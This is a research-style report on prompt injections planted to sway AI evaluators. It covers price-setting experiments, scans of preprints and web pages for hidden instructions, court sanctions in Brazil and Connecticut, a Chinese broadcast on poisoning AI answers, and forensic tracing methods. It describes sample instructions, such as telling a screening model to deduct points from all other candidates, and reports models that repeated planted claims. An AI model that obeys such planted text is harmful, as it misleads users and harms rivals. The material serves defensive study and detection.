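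Lee and Park report profits on an index where 0 is the normal competitive level and 1 is what the firms would earn by jointly setting the most profitable price. With two firms using GPT-4o, one discouraging comment lowered the index from 0.61 to −1.88. Under the study's demand formula, profits reach zero at about −1.95, so the firms' average profit fell by about 97%. It fell by about 42% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost to zero with GPT-4o-mini. In tests on three small open models, no single neutral comment had a statistically significant effect, so the loss did not come from adding text alone.

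These averages include the attacker's own profits. When the misled firm cut its price, its competitor followed, moving its own price 83% to 99% as far in two-firm markets. Customers paid less, and both firms' profits fell. A seller who displaces a rival in an assistant's recommendations gains customers immediately, but a firm that starts a price war this way would profit only if the rival eventually gave up, which the simulations did not test.

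## Scans of papers and web pages for planted instructions

Researchers wrote the planted text in the experiments, but other teams have searched real papers, web pages and links for instructions planted by others. Most of what they found either promotes whoever planted it or is unrelated to an evaluator's verdict. Only one of the texts they have published contains a clear instruction for a model to lower rivals' scores.

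### Papers that ask for praise

In 2025, Nikkei reporters searched English-language preprints on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reports that 17 papers contained instructions telling AI tools to review them favourably. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Japan, South Korea and China.

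Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, ran a similar search on 7 July 2025 and found 18 papers, one more than Nikkei. Ten asked for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept, and two for both. The other three told the model which strengths to praise and which minor faults to mention. All 18 texts promoted the paper they were in, and none mentioned a competing one. Seven were identical, and Lin suspects that authors copied them from one another.

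One author defended planted instructions as a way to catch reviewers who use AI improperly. Lin doubts this explanation, because a trap for reviewers would work without a request for praise.

Lin found no such text on four other preprint servers or in published papers on Google Scholar. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* repeated Nikkei's figure. More than a year later, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) still cited Lin's figure. All these accounts draw on nearly the same small set of papers.

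The absence of sabotage from that set is weak evidence that authors don't attempt it. Lin searched for known phrases, such as requests for a positive review, and an instruction to reject someone else's paper would probably not contain them. Lin also notes that authors could plant text in their conference submission and remove it before posting the paper publicly. Outsiders usually cannot search the submitted versions.

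An author also has little reason to plant instructions that sabotage a rival in their own paper, because reviewers normally judge each paper separately. To harm a competitor, the author would have to plant the text somewhere else.

### Companies that promote themselves

Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. It found 50 different instructions from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. The companies attached the instructions to buttons for summarising a page with AI, and used them to ask the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one sold security products.

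All 50 instructions were self-promoting. Microsoft's report also includes a hypothetical story called "Competitor sabotage", in which a freelancer's assistant keeps recommending one invoicing service over equally good alternatives. In the terms used for shopping assistants, this is displacement, because the story includes no instruction to judge the alternatives negatively.

Microsoft counted only promotional instructions, so it might have left out an instruction to distrust a competitor. But the keywords it recommends for finding these links are about memory, trust and citation, and a lasting instruction against a competitor would probably use some of the same words. If links with instructions against competitors had been common in the email traffic, Microsoft would have had a fair chance of noticing them. So its result is somewhat better evidence than Lin's that sabotage was rare in the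 material searched.

The security company Palo Alto Networks published 12 cases from its monitoring of the web in March 2026. Three were self-promotion by a fake betting site that claimed to be the official one, a job-seeker's personal website, and a spa that wanted only positive reviews. The other nine tried to make AI systems produce useless output, delete data, reveal information or spend money. The company had also found a self-promoting scam advertisement whose page contained 24 attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it.

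The spa's text comes closest to sabotage. Palo Alto Networks says the text pushed the model to invent comparisons in the spa's favour, which could harm competing spas, but the company names no competitor. Of all the company's detections, 28.6% aimed to produce irrelevant output and 8.1% to promote a site in search results. The company does not list harming a competitor as a purpose, although 24.8% of the detections fall under "others".

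Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, describes two campaigns. One used fake software documentation to make AI agents pay for a licence and did not involve evaluation. The other used a website impersonating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The site contained instructions for models to treat it as the official site and rank it first.

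If that worked, DeBank would lose visitors to the fake site. The text was still self-promoting, because it contained no instructions to judge DeBank unfavorably. An impersonator depends on its target's good name and gains nothing by damaging it. None of the 26 models Zscaler tested accepted the fake site when they could compare it with the official one.

One site selling running shoes appears in both Zscaler's list and Palo Alto Networks' 12 cases, so adding the companies' counts would count at least one site twice. Neither company says how many pages it searched, so their cases show that such sites exist but not how common they are.

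### Searches of the open web

In April 2026, Google described a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. Google first looked for common injection phrases, then had its Gemini model judge whether the text was out of place, and then had people check the results. Many of the initial matches were harmless, because research papers and security articles quote injections to explain them.

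Google sorted most of the genuine planted instructions it found into pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion in search results, attempts to keep AI agents away, data theft and vandalism. It gave no totals and had no category for attacks on competitors. The number of malicious instructions it found rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but that category covers data theft and vandalism, so the increase is not evidence about sabotage of rivals.

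Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, report the counts that Google left out. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million sites, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Adding results from two search services that index internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387.

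The researchers then labelled each instruction by its purpose. Some instructions have more than one label, so the numbers below add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting content or personal data from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI agents | 3,096 | 245 |
| No clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
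| Extracting data | 13 | 10 |

Only the instructions about reputation, roughly a tenth of the total, clearly try to influence a verdict. Most of them promote a product, a page or a business. Another 48, on 40 pages, promote a job candidate. These were public web pages, not CVs sent to employers, so they are a poor guide to how many job applications contain planted text. Some employers plant text in application forms to catch applicants who use AI agents, and the researchers count that as detection.

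Khodayari and colleagues have no category for harming a rival, but one of their published examples would fit one. The page contains instructions for a screening model to give one candidate top marks and deduct points from every other candidate. This is both a self-promoting injection and a sabotage injection, although it names no rival and the researchers filed it under reputation. The deduction could work only if the model scores candidates against one another.

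Another text is harder to classify. It tells models that its page is the authority on a subject and that they should trust no other source. Taken literally, this is an instruction to downrank every other source, but its main purpose seems to be getting the page cited. The researchers found 541 copies, all on one site. Classifying the text as sabotage would therefore make sabotage look fairly common if each copy were counted, but would add only one case if sites were counted.

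| Search | What was a find | Finds | Aimed at a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei Asia | Requests for a good review in arXiv preprints | 17 papers | 0 |
| Lin | Known phrases in preprints and published papers | 18 papers | 0 |
| Microsoft | Promotional instructions in links to AI assistants | 50 instructions | 0 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Instructions to AI systems in web pages | 12 published cases | 0 |
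| Zscaler | Malicious websites with instructions to AI agents | 2 campaigns | 0 |
| Google | Known phrases in web pages, then checks by Gemini and people | No total | No count |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Known phrases in web pages, then checks by people | 15,387 instructions | At least 1, plus 541 arguable copies |

The last figure could rise if someone rechecked the planted instructions for attacks on rivals. The researchers published about 20 examples in full, one of which is a sabotage injection, but they presumably chose these as illustrations, so the examples cannot be used to estimate how common such injections are. A recount would take little time, because the researchers also released the planted texts with identifying details removed, and only 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions.

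### What the scans would miss

How much an empty result means depends on how likely the scan was to catch sabotage. Suppose that N sabotage injections exist and that the scan has the same independent chance q of catching each one. Then

chance of finding none = (1 − q)^N

If q is 50%, a scan has only about a 3% chance of missing all five injections. If q is 1%, it has a 5% chance of missing all 298. If q is zero, an empty result is compatible with any number of injections. For sabotage, q was probably close to zero in Lin's search, because Lin searched for phrases used to request praise.

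In the web scan by Khodayari and colleagues, 99% of the instructions found tell a model to abandon its current task, partly because many of the phrases they searched for were of this kind. The researchers call their count a lower bound and say it may miss instructions that are implicit, disguised or in languages other than English.

None of the scans would count planted false claims, because these contain no instruction. If Birch published a page falsely stating that Alder's roads had cracked, neither a search for injection phrases nor a person checking whether the text addresses an AI system would flag it. Someone would have to check whether the roads had cracked. The economists who studied hotel reviews avoided this problem by comparing two sites with different posting rules, but the scans include no such comparison.

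Scans miss some self-promotion for the same reason. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes an attack that raised papers' scores by rewording their abstracts, which leaves no planted instruction for a scan to find. If scans missed sabotage and self-promotion at the same rate, the ratio between them would be unchanged, but several features of the scans make them more likely to miss sabotage.

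Scans mostly cover material published by the person or company it promotes. Authors post their own preprints, and companies put the buttons on their own websites. A rival who wanted to harm Alder might instead use a review, a client's reference or a comment. On Common Crawl, Khodayari and colleagues traced 80.6% of the instructions to the site's operator and 17.6% to people who had posted their own content there, such as job advertisements. Only 220 instructions, or 1.8%, came from comments and similar user contributions.

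Those 220 are the most likely place in the archive to find text that someone added to another person's page. Even if all of them were attacks, which is very unlikely, they would be a small share of the total. But Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login and most social media, where people post much of what they write about each other. Google plans a separate study of social media.

Sabotage could also exceed the share from users, because a competitor can use its own website to attack Alder. Researchers similarly used one of a laboratory's pages to steer assistants away from the laboratory's official site. The job candidate's page that marks down all other candidates works the same way.

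A snapshot is more likely to catch planted instructions that stay online for a long time. Of the pages with planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues could check in a web archive, about two-thirds already had them a year earlier. If an archive copied a page on one random day in the year, it would be 26 times as likely to catch text that was online all year as text that was online for two weeks. A job-seeker may leave a personal page up for years, but somebody trying to influence one tender needs the text online only while the evaluator is reading.

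### The case that sabotage is rare

The scans may also have found little sabotage because there is little to find. The theory of contests predicts this for the places they searched, because an attacker gains very little by removing one rival from a large field of applicants or papers. Attackers gain more there from self-promotion, which is what the scans found.

The instruction to mark down every other candidate fits this account, because lowering all the other scores has the same effect on the ranking as raising one's own. Marking down only one applicant out of 200 would achieve almost nothing. An instruction against all the others also takes no more work to write than an instruction against one, and the planter doesn't need to know who the rivals are.

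Self-promotion is also easy. Microsoft traced the instructions it found to freely available tools that let website owners add the buttons without writing anything themselves. None of the scans found a similar tool for attacking competitors. A company caught asking assistants to remember it can call that marketing, as the people who sell the tools do. The company would find it much harder to defend an instruction on its own website to avoid a named competitor.

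Google makes the related point that attackers in general weigh costs against benefits. Injections used to be difficult, and AI systems often failed to carry out the attacker's wishes even when an injection worked. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, even small models followed the planted instructions in at most 8% of trials. But unreliable results also discourage self-promotion, so they cannot explain why the scans found so much more self-promotion than sabotage. Differences in cost, risk and reward are more plausible explanations.

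Sabotage injections are therefore probably rare in preprints and job-seekers' web pages. Microsoft's result suggests the same for companies, since 31 of them were willing to manipulate assistants, but all the instructions it found promoted the company itself. However, the theory predicts the most sabotage where two or three known rivals compete for one prize, as in a small tender or a final shortlist. None of these scans covered bids or employers' files on finalists, which are confidential.

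## Reported cases of deliberate harm to a rival

Journalists, police and judges sometimes bring to light material that scans of the web cannot reach. In 2026 they reported several incidents in China, Brazil and the United States in which somebody allegedly set out to harm a competitor or an opponent. The reports use words like "poison" and "sabotage" for very different conduct, so four questions help to compare them:

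1. Was there a rival?
2. Did somebody plant content?
3. Did an AI evaluator read it?
4. Did a verdict change?

In the invented tender, all four answers are yes, because Alder's score fell from 81 to 58 when the evaluator read Birch's bid. Real cases usually have better evidence on the first two questions than on the last two. A victim can often show that a text exists, but usually only the operator of the AI system can check whether the system read it. Even the operator still has to work out what the verdict would have been without the text.

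### An admission on Chinese television

On 15 March 2026, World Consumer Rights Day, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV devoted part of its annual consumer programme to GEO. The transcript in Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?* includes interviews with several people who sell GEO services. A Mr Wang said his company had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get a client into the top three on any AI platform. A Mr Cheng said people trust the answers because they don't realise they are reading advertising.

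The remarks about rivals came from a Mr Li, who runs a GEO tool called Liqing. Li used "poison" for any misleading material fed to AI models, including a company's exaggerations about itself, such as a firm that leads the Beijing market claiming to lead all of northern China. He also described a company that cannot improve its own position, cannot bear to see a competitor do well, and so plants poison about the competitor. When the reporter asked whether he meant smearing, Li agreed and said it could be done.

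Li gave the example of smartphone makers. An AI answer has room for five brands, or ten at most, and each maker may spend about 100 million yuan a year on advertising. He suggested that a few million yuan for poisoning AI answers is affordable by comparison. This fits the theory of contests fairly well. A company that has already failed to promote itself into the answer gains little from more self-promotion, so even a modest benefit from sabotage looks attractive. The company that can't bear a competitor's success seems to be acting more out of spite.

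Li knows the trade, but he has a commercial interest in making GEO sound powerful. He named no client, no target and no AI answer that had changed. When the reporter asked who was doing this for brands, he said all kinds of GEO companies were, but he did not describe doing it himself.

Huanqiu's summary of the same broadcast, *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告*, makes Li's admission sound firmer. In it, Li gives the example of people who "maliciously" poison competitors. The transcript is the better guide to what he admitted, and there he speaks as an imaginary company and does not use that word.

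The programme also included a demonstration, which tested the promotion of a fake product rather than harm to a rival. An industry insider bought Li's software on a shopping site and invented a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with absurd features such as quantum-entanglement sensors. The software wrote more than ten promotional articles with made-up customer feedback and ratings. Two hours after two of them went online, an AI model used one of the articles as its source, described the wristband as a real product and repeated the absurd features.

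The insider then published 11 articles over three days and asked AI models to recommend a health wristband. Two models placed the Apollo-9 near the top of their recommendations. This result is more striking than the first because the question did not mention the product.

All the articles praised the Apollo-9, and the programme showed none that attacked a competitor. The Apollo-9 presumably displaced some real wristbands by pushing them down the two lists, but the programme did not identify any. The demonstration therefore supports the claim that AI models repeat planted praise, but it did not test Li's claim about smears. Getting models to repeat smears may well be harder, since only two of the 11 models in the test Sissons describes cited the false accusations.

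### Smears of carmakers in Shanghai

A police case in Shanghai at first resembles what Li described. According to Huanqiu, several carmakers complained to the police in February 2026 that false stories about them had long been circulating online. The stories included made-up claims of fatal accidents, dangerous batteries, collapsing sales and enormous losses. A police officer explained that an AI rewriting tool might omit the collision from a report of a battery fire after a crash, so that the car seemed to have caught fire during normal driving.

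In March the police arrested two people, Liang and Guo, who had used about 4,000 accounts to publish more than 700,000 posts. Internet Info Agency (2026) names the electric-car maker NIO as a target of what appears to be the same operation. It reports that the posts drew 80 million views in total and that NIO plans to sue for damages.

AI helped to write these posts, but neither account mentions an attempt to influence AI answers or a competitor that hired Liang and Guo. They told the police that they wanted attention and the rewards that online platforms pay new users for original articles. The police suspect them of running an illegal business.

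The pair's earnings support this explanation. They made a little over 80,000 yuan, or about 0.11 yuan per post, which looks more like a platform reward than a fee for sabotage. Li told CCTV that websites charge tens of yuan to publish a single article. If a competitor had paid the pair even 10 yuan per post, they would have received about 7 million yuan. This comparison is rough, because the fee Li quoted goes to the website and a secret client might have paid in some other way.

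The posts may have influenced AI evaluators even though nobody was trying to influence an AI system. A shopping assistant that searched for information on electric cars could have found some of them and recommended a different make, and the carmaker would have lost a sale. Neither account reports a test of whether this happened.

The police announced another case at the same time that did involve competing businesses. In an article on the messaging app WeChat, an account falsely claimed to be working with a Shanghai hospital on a stem-cell treatment for kidney disease. The company behind the account wanted to attract patients for other hospitals it served. The Shanghai hospital complained that the article had damaged its reputation, and the police penalised two of the people responsible. But the article used the hospital's good name to win patients' trust, much as the fake DeBank site used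 DeBank's, and did not try to make anyone think less of the hospital. Here too, the police described AI as the writer, not as the intended reader.

### Montway v. Nexus

Montway and SGT, which arrange car transport for dealers, banks and private owners, are suing Nexus, a competing broker, in the United States. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet summarises and criticises a ruling in the case in *court allows TM and false advertising claims against “toxic backlink” SEO disparagement campaign* (Tushnet, 2026).

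Montway and SGT, two car-transport companies, accuse Nexus of putting links to their sites on disreputable websites so that Google would trust their sites less. They allege that Google judges how trustworthy a site is partly by the quality of its backlinks, which are links to it from other websites. The clickable words on some of these links referred to online casinos, heroin or hiding illegal funds. Other links showed SGT's web address but led to a gambling site. *US Judge Lets Toxic Backlink Sabotage Claim Proceed as False Advertising* (Fernandez, 2026), a post on a marketing agency's blog, reports that Montway counted more than 2,350 links between April and October 2025.

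On 2 June 2026, Judge Matthew Kennelly of the federal court for northern Illinois refused to dismiss most of the claims. At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether they describe something the law forbids. Nobody has yet proved that Nexus placed the links.

| Claim | Ruling | Court's reasoning | Tushnet's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| False advertising, under the federal Lanham Act | Goes ahead | The words on the links were false, and the campaign was comparable to negative advertising | A similar purpose doesn't make links a traditional form of advertising |
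| Trademark infringement | Goes ahead | People might connect the companies with disreputable sites | This may be false disparagement, but it isn't trademark confusion |
| Tarnishment of a famous trademark | Goes ahead | Long use and heavy spending on advertising were enough to allege fame | The court did not cite the legal standard for fame |
| Illinois consumer protection | Goes ahead | Follows from the federal claims | Reasonable if the federal claims stand |
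| California unfair competition | Dismissed | Google's headquarters in California do not place the injury there | Agrees |

The false-advertising claim has three main steps. First, the words on a link are a statement about where it leads, and that statement was false. Second, the links count as commercial advertising, which the court accepted partly because Montway and SGT had spent heavily on search marketing and Nexus had allegedly interfered with it. Third, the links caused harm because fewer customers reached Montway's and SGT's websites.

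Tushnet objects most strongly to the second step, because the court had to decide whether Nexus was advertising, and Montway's spending shows only that Montway advertises. She also calls the theory of harm "purely algorithmic", since the damage comes from Google's ranking and would occur even if no customer ever saw one of the links. In her view, the older common law of unfair competition might cover such conduct, but the Lanham Act does not cover every kind of unfair competition.

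Her objection matters for text planted for AI evaluators. If Birch publishes a false story about cracked roads and an assistant repeats it, a person reads the false statement. If the story only lowers a score, the harm comes through an algorithm, like the harm Montway alleges. An instruction to mark Alder down is even harder to treat as false advertising, because an instruction is neither true nor false. A harmed rival may also be able to sue the company that runs the AI, as in the Munich ruling against Google that Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

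The lawsuit concerns Google's search algorithm as Montway describes it, and does not allege that a language model read the links and gave a verdict. It also does not yet supply evidence that the links worked. Fernandez points out that the reported ruling contains no measurement of lost rankings or visitors. Even a measured fall in visitors might have had another cause, such as a change in Google's algorithm or a competitor's better website.

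### An instruction against the defendant in Brazil

The theory predicts the most sabotage when there are only two contestants, as in most lawsuits. On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, punished two lawyers for planting an instruction aimed at the other side. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, written for a Brazilian bar association, quotes from the judgment.

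The lawyers represented a worker claiming overtime, severance and other payments in a case worth about 842,500 reais. They hid an instruction in the document that opened the case. It was meant to make any AI system that processed the document produce a weak defence and not challenge the worker's evidence.

The court found that the lawyers wanted to influence AI systems used by either the opponent or the court, "to the detriment of the defendant" (translation from Zeller, *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, published by a security company). A court has therefore found intent to harm an opponent in this case, while in the Montway case that intent is still an allegation.

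The text could have harmed the defendant in two ways. If the court had used AI to draft a judgment, the draft might have favoured the worker. This resembles Birch's attack on Alder, because the AI would have misjudged the defendant's case. But if the defendant's lawyer had used AI to write the defence, the defence might have been poor, and a human judge who read it fairly could still have ruled against the defendant.

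The second way resembles the sabotage in Lazear's workplace model, where employees reduce a colleague's actual output. The attack on Alder did not make its bid any worse. Also, an AI system that drafts a defence is not an evaluator, so only the attempt to influence the court's system fits the definition of a sabotage injection.

Neither kind of harm occurred. The defendant never responded to the claim, so there was no defence to weaken, and the judge upheld part of the claim. The judge still fined the lawyers 10% of the claim's value (about 84,250 reais, or $16,000), half the legal maximum. The judge considered the offence complete once the lawyers filed the document, whether or not anyone used AI to read it.

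Brazilian law normally leaves the discipline of lawyers to their professional body. The judge decided that this protection did not cover a lawyer who acts as an agent of "sabotage of the judicial system", a phrase Sagin quotes from the judgment in Portuguese. The client escaped punishment because drafting the document was the lawyers' job.

Accounts differ on how the court discovered the instruction. Sagin credits the judge, who noticed oddities in the document. Zeller credits Galileu, an AI tool that Brazil's labour courts use to review documents and prepare drafts, and cites a news report that Galileu raised an alert and blocked the suspicious text. *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), an analysis by the São Paulo law firm Elias, Matias Advogados, also mentions reports that Galileu found it.

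The difference affects the third question. If Galileu found the instruction, an AI system read it and did not follow it, but if the judge found it unaided, it may be that no AI system read it. Sagin doubts that Brazilian courts' systems generally filter out such text, but he bases this on public documentation, which might not describe every safeguard.

A later case makes it more plausible that Galileu can detect concealed instructions. OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that Galileu detected one in a document filed by a lawyer in Salvador, Bahia. A labour court there fined the lawyer. The entry describes an attempt to influence the court's AI but does not specify whether the text attacked the opposing side, so it is weak evidence of sabotage.

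### A request for a default in Connecticut

Judge Walter Spader of the Connecticut Superior Court punished a similar attempt on 6 August 2026. This appears to be the first American decision to penalise a prompt injection aimed at a court, according to *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026). Matthew Elliott was suing New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer. Spader was reading the case file on paper when he noticed unusual gaps and found hidden instructions.

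*Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (Masnick, 2026) quotes the judge's order. In July, the plaintiff, Elliott, had filed a motion for a default, a ruling against a party for failing to take a required step in time. A court clerk had already refused him one. Hidden text in the motion instructed any AI system reading it to agree with the motion and help get the refusal reversed.

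The instruction reads like a self-promoting injection because it favoured Elliott's own filing and did not criticise the defendant, but agreeing with the filing meant supporting a default against New York Bariatric Group. Anything that raises a plaintiff's chance of winning a motion lowers the defendant's by the same amount, whereas in a large pool of job applicants, many rivals share the loss.

Self-promotion can therefore do as much damage as sabotage in a two-party dispute. The distinction still helps show what the planter intended. Elliott wanted an AI system to accept his argument, while the Brazilian lawyers also wanted their opponent to argue badly.

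Elliott told the judge that he had been auditing the court's AI systems. Some of his motions had come back with only the word "denied", and he wanted to know whether anyone had read them. Lin's objection to a similar excuse from a scientific author applies here too, because Elliott could have checked for an AI reader without asking it to take his side.

Judge Spader did not believe him either. He pointed out that Elliott could have addressed any AI reader in visible text, and treated the concealment as evidence of a malicious purpose. Elliott also kept hiding text after the judge warned him. Later filings contained hidden nonsense, a greeting and a link to a video about the vampire Nosferatu. Elliott called these a joke, which is plausible for a greeting but does not explain the original instruction.

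Judge Spader, quoted in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026), compared the concealed text to a private conversation with the judge, which is improper because the other side cannot answer it. Connecticut already required people to verify what AI tools write for them, but that rule did not cover a litigant who tampers with what someone else's tool reads. Spader relied instead on the court's general power to protect its proceedings and cited a Brazilian decision in support.

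As a penalty, Elliott must now file documents on paper instead of electronically, but he can continue with the lawsuit and use AI to prepare his filings. The judge uses AI in his own work, including Google's Gemini to translate the Brazilian decision. But the court does not use AI to review filings, so the instruction did not affect any ruling.

Spader noted that the instruction was addressed to any AI tool a reader might use, including the opposing lawyers' tools. Masnick mentions tests by lawyers in which some AI models quickly pointed out concealed instructions and others did not. A court that relied on AI summaries might therefore have been misled, depending on which model it used.

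The judges in Connecticut and Parauapebas each punished an attempt, so neither had to establish that the planted text had worked. Their findings are good evidence that people plant such instructions against opponents, but not of how often an AI system would follow them.

### Jobs, grants and public contracts

None of these incidents concerned a job, a grant or a public contract. The closest case in hiring is the web page Khodayari and colleagues found that contained an instruction against all other candidates. An employer's AI would have read the page only if it looked up that candidate, and it is unclear whether any did. Elias, Matias Advogados warn that a CV could manipulate a screening system, but they describe no actual case.

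The dispute over the UKRI-funded cybersecurity call does not show that any grant applicant planted text against another. In procurement, the same law firm lists commercial proposals among the documents that might contain concealed instructions, but again gives no example. It is unknown whether a bidder has ever used such an instruction against a competitor.

Sabotage would be less likely to come to light in these three fields than in court. Each side in a lawsuit receives the other's filings and has a strong reason to look for faults in them, and a judge who discovers misconduct usually explains the decision in writing. A rejected job applicant doesn't see the other applicants' CVs, and Alder never saw Birch's bid. An employer or funder that found planted text could discard the application and tell nobody. Even if no cases had been reported, that would be weak evidence that nobody had tried.

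### The cases against the four questions

| Case | Was there a rival? | Did somebody plant content? | Did an AI evaluator read it? | Did a verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li's remarks to CCTV | Yes, but unnamed | Li said it could be done but gave no example | Unknown | Unknown |
| CCTV's wristband demonstration | Other wristbands, none of them attacked | Yes, all of it praise | Yes | Yes, in the wristband's favour |
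| Posts about carmakers, Shanghai | No rival known to be involved | Yes, according to police | Unknown | Unknown |
| False hospital partnership, Shanghai | Yes, other hospitals | Yes, but it borrowed the hospital's good name | Unknown | Unknown |
| Montway v. Nexus | Yes | Alleged, not proved | No, the case concerns a search algorithm | Alleged, not measured |
| Parauapebas, Brazil | Yes, the defendant | Yes, as the court found | Disputed, though the court's AI tool may have detected it | No |
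| Salvador, Brazil | An opposing party, but the text may not have attacked it | Yes, according to the OECD entry | The court's AI tool reportedly detected it | No change reported |
| Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group | Yes, the defendant | Yes, as the court found | Not at the court | No |
| Job candidate's web page | Yes, all other candidates | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

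## Finding planted text and testing whether it changed a decision

In most of the reported cases, nobody established whether an AI evaluator read the planted text or whether a verdict changed. Suppose Alder loses the road contract and complains to the town that something other than its own bid lowered its score. To answer, the town has to recover what its evaluator read, find the suspicious passage and test whether the verdict changes without it. In other fields, an investigator may first have to show that an AI was involved.

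### Whether an AI made the decision

The town knows that it used an AI evaluator. An author who receives a hostile review may not know whether one was used, because the reviewer could have pasted the paper into a private chatbot without telling anyone. The paper and the review survive in such cases, and the chatbot may keep a history, but the editors would need the reviewer's cooperation to see it. FirstPrinciples' *Peer review in the age of AI* (2025), a commentary written with AI assistance, therefore goes too far in arguing that planted instructions leave no trace. It also argues that no standards exist for preserving the reviewer's prompts.

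Editors can also examine the review itself. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) explains that ordinary detectors often fail to distinguish a review written by a model from one written by a person and polished by a model. The distinction matters because many venues allow polishing, and because text planted in a paper can't change the verdict through a chatbot that received only a finished review to polish.

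Detectors that rely on style can also be unfair to individuals. A phrase may be rare among human reviewers, but a detector that looks for it will flag every review by the few people who use it habitually. Even a 1% false positive rate would lead to about 100 false accusations at a conference with 10,000 human-written reviews.

Rao and colleagues tested a way to detect model-written reviews without relying on writing style. The organisers add an instruction to each paper that human readers will not notice, asking any model that reviews the paper to include a specific harmless phrase, and then look for that phrase in the review. This is itself a prompt injection, but it is not meant to change the verdict. The organisers pick the phrase at random for each paper, so they can calculate the risk of a chance match without knowing how reviewers write.

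One kind of phrase was an invented citation, drawn from 109,989 combinations of surname and year. Someone writing a review unaided would have at most a 1 in 109,989 chance of matching it, so the chance of a false match among 10,000 such reviews is at most about 9%. The Bonferroni correction, the usual way to reduce this risk, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each match would have to be rarer than 1 in 200,000. No citation from this list is that rare, so the organisers would be unable to flag anybody. Rao and colleagues designed a less conservative test that still limits the overall risk, and it produced no false positives in more than 10,000 reviews.

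The citation appeared in 98.6% of the AI-written reviews on average. More than 94% of the marked reviews kept their mark after another model reworded them. The method also worked for up to 89% of AI-written reviews of proposals to the US National Science Foundation.

These results come from models such as ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A newer model that ignores instructions in documents would also ignore this one, so a missing phrase is only weak evidence that a person wrote the review. If the phrase appears, a model wrote at least part of the review, but the reviewer may still have chosen the score. A rejected author cannot use the method afterwards, because the organisers have to add the instruction before they send the paper out.

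### Recovering what the model read

To reconstruct Alder's evaluation, the town needs its own instructions to the model, both bids, any references or reviews, and the text of every web page the system fetched. It also needs the model's exact version and settings. The bids are the easiest to obtain because a buyer normally keeps them, but the model may have read something different from what an official sees on the page.

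In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical when printed. The text extracted from the second version also included a sixth problem and several odd instructions. Howard gave each version to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, and asked for a complete answer sheet. Both solved the sixth problem when it was in the file, but remarked that it was not on the visible page. Neither visibly obeyed the hidden instructions.

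Howard ran each assistant only once per version and does not claim to measure a failure rate. The experiment still shows why an investigator should compare the visible page with the extracted text. Anything that appears only in the extracted text was available to the model but not to a human reader. The town should use the same extraction software as its evaluator, because another program might extract different text.

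A mismatch does not prove wrongdoing, because files often contain text meant for search tools or screen readers, and scanning errors also cause differences. Someone has to read the extra text and decide whether it addresses an AI system.

The comparison finds nothing if Birch has openly published a false story about Alder's roads, because a person and a model would read the same words. It also misses an instruction that anyone can see. To check the false story, the town needs outside evidence such as inspection reports.

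Web pages are harder to recover than bids because they change. A page the evaluator fetched in March may be gone by June, and repeating the search may return different pages. A web archive might have a copy, but a copy from another day cannot show what the evaluator read. The town has a reliable record only if its system saved the text, address and time of each page when it fetched it. If the system saved only the final score, the town can still examine the bids but cannot rule out a web page as the cause.

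### Tracing a verdict to a passage

Once the town has the input, it may have hundreds of passages to check. Source tracing means working out which passage of the input caused a given output. The obvious method, removing one passage at a time and seeing how much the output changes, fails when several passages favor the same output.

Suppose two reviews in Alder's file repeat the same false story. The evaluator rejects Alder 90% of the time when it reads both, 88% when it reads only one, and 20% when it reads neither. Removing either review alone lowers the rejection rate by 2 points, so each looks harmless, but removing both lowers it by 70 points.

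The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids this mistake by averaging a passage's effect over every order in which someone could add the passages. With v for the rejection rate, the value for review A when there are only two reviews is

½ × [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)]

This gives ½ × 68 + ½ × 2 = 35 points for each review, which adds up to the full 70. But the number of possible orders grows so quickly that even estimating the value becomes slow for a long document.

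*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) introduced a faster search. If the input has 200 passages and the investigator wants the five most influential, TracLLM first divides the input into eight groups of 25. It scores each group's contribution to the output, keeps the five highest-scoring groups and splits those in half. It repeats this until only single passages remain. The scores combine the Shapley value with two simpler measures, one of which tests each group alone.

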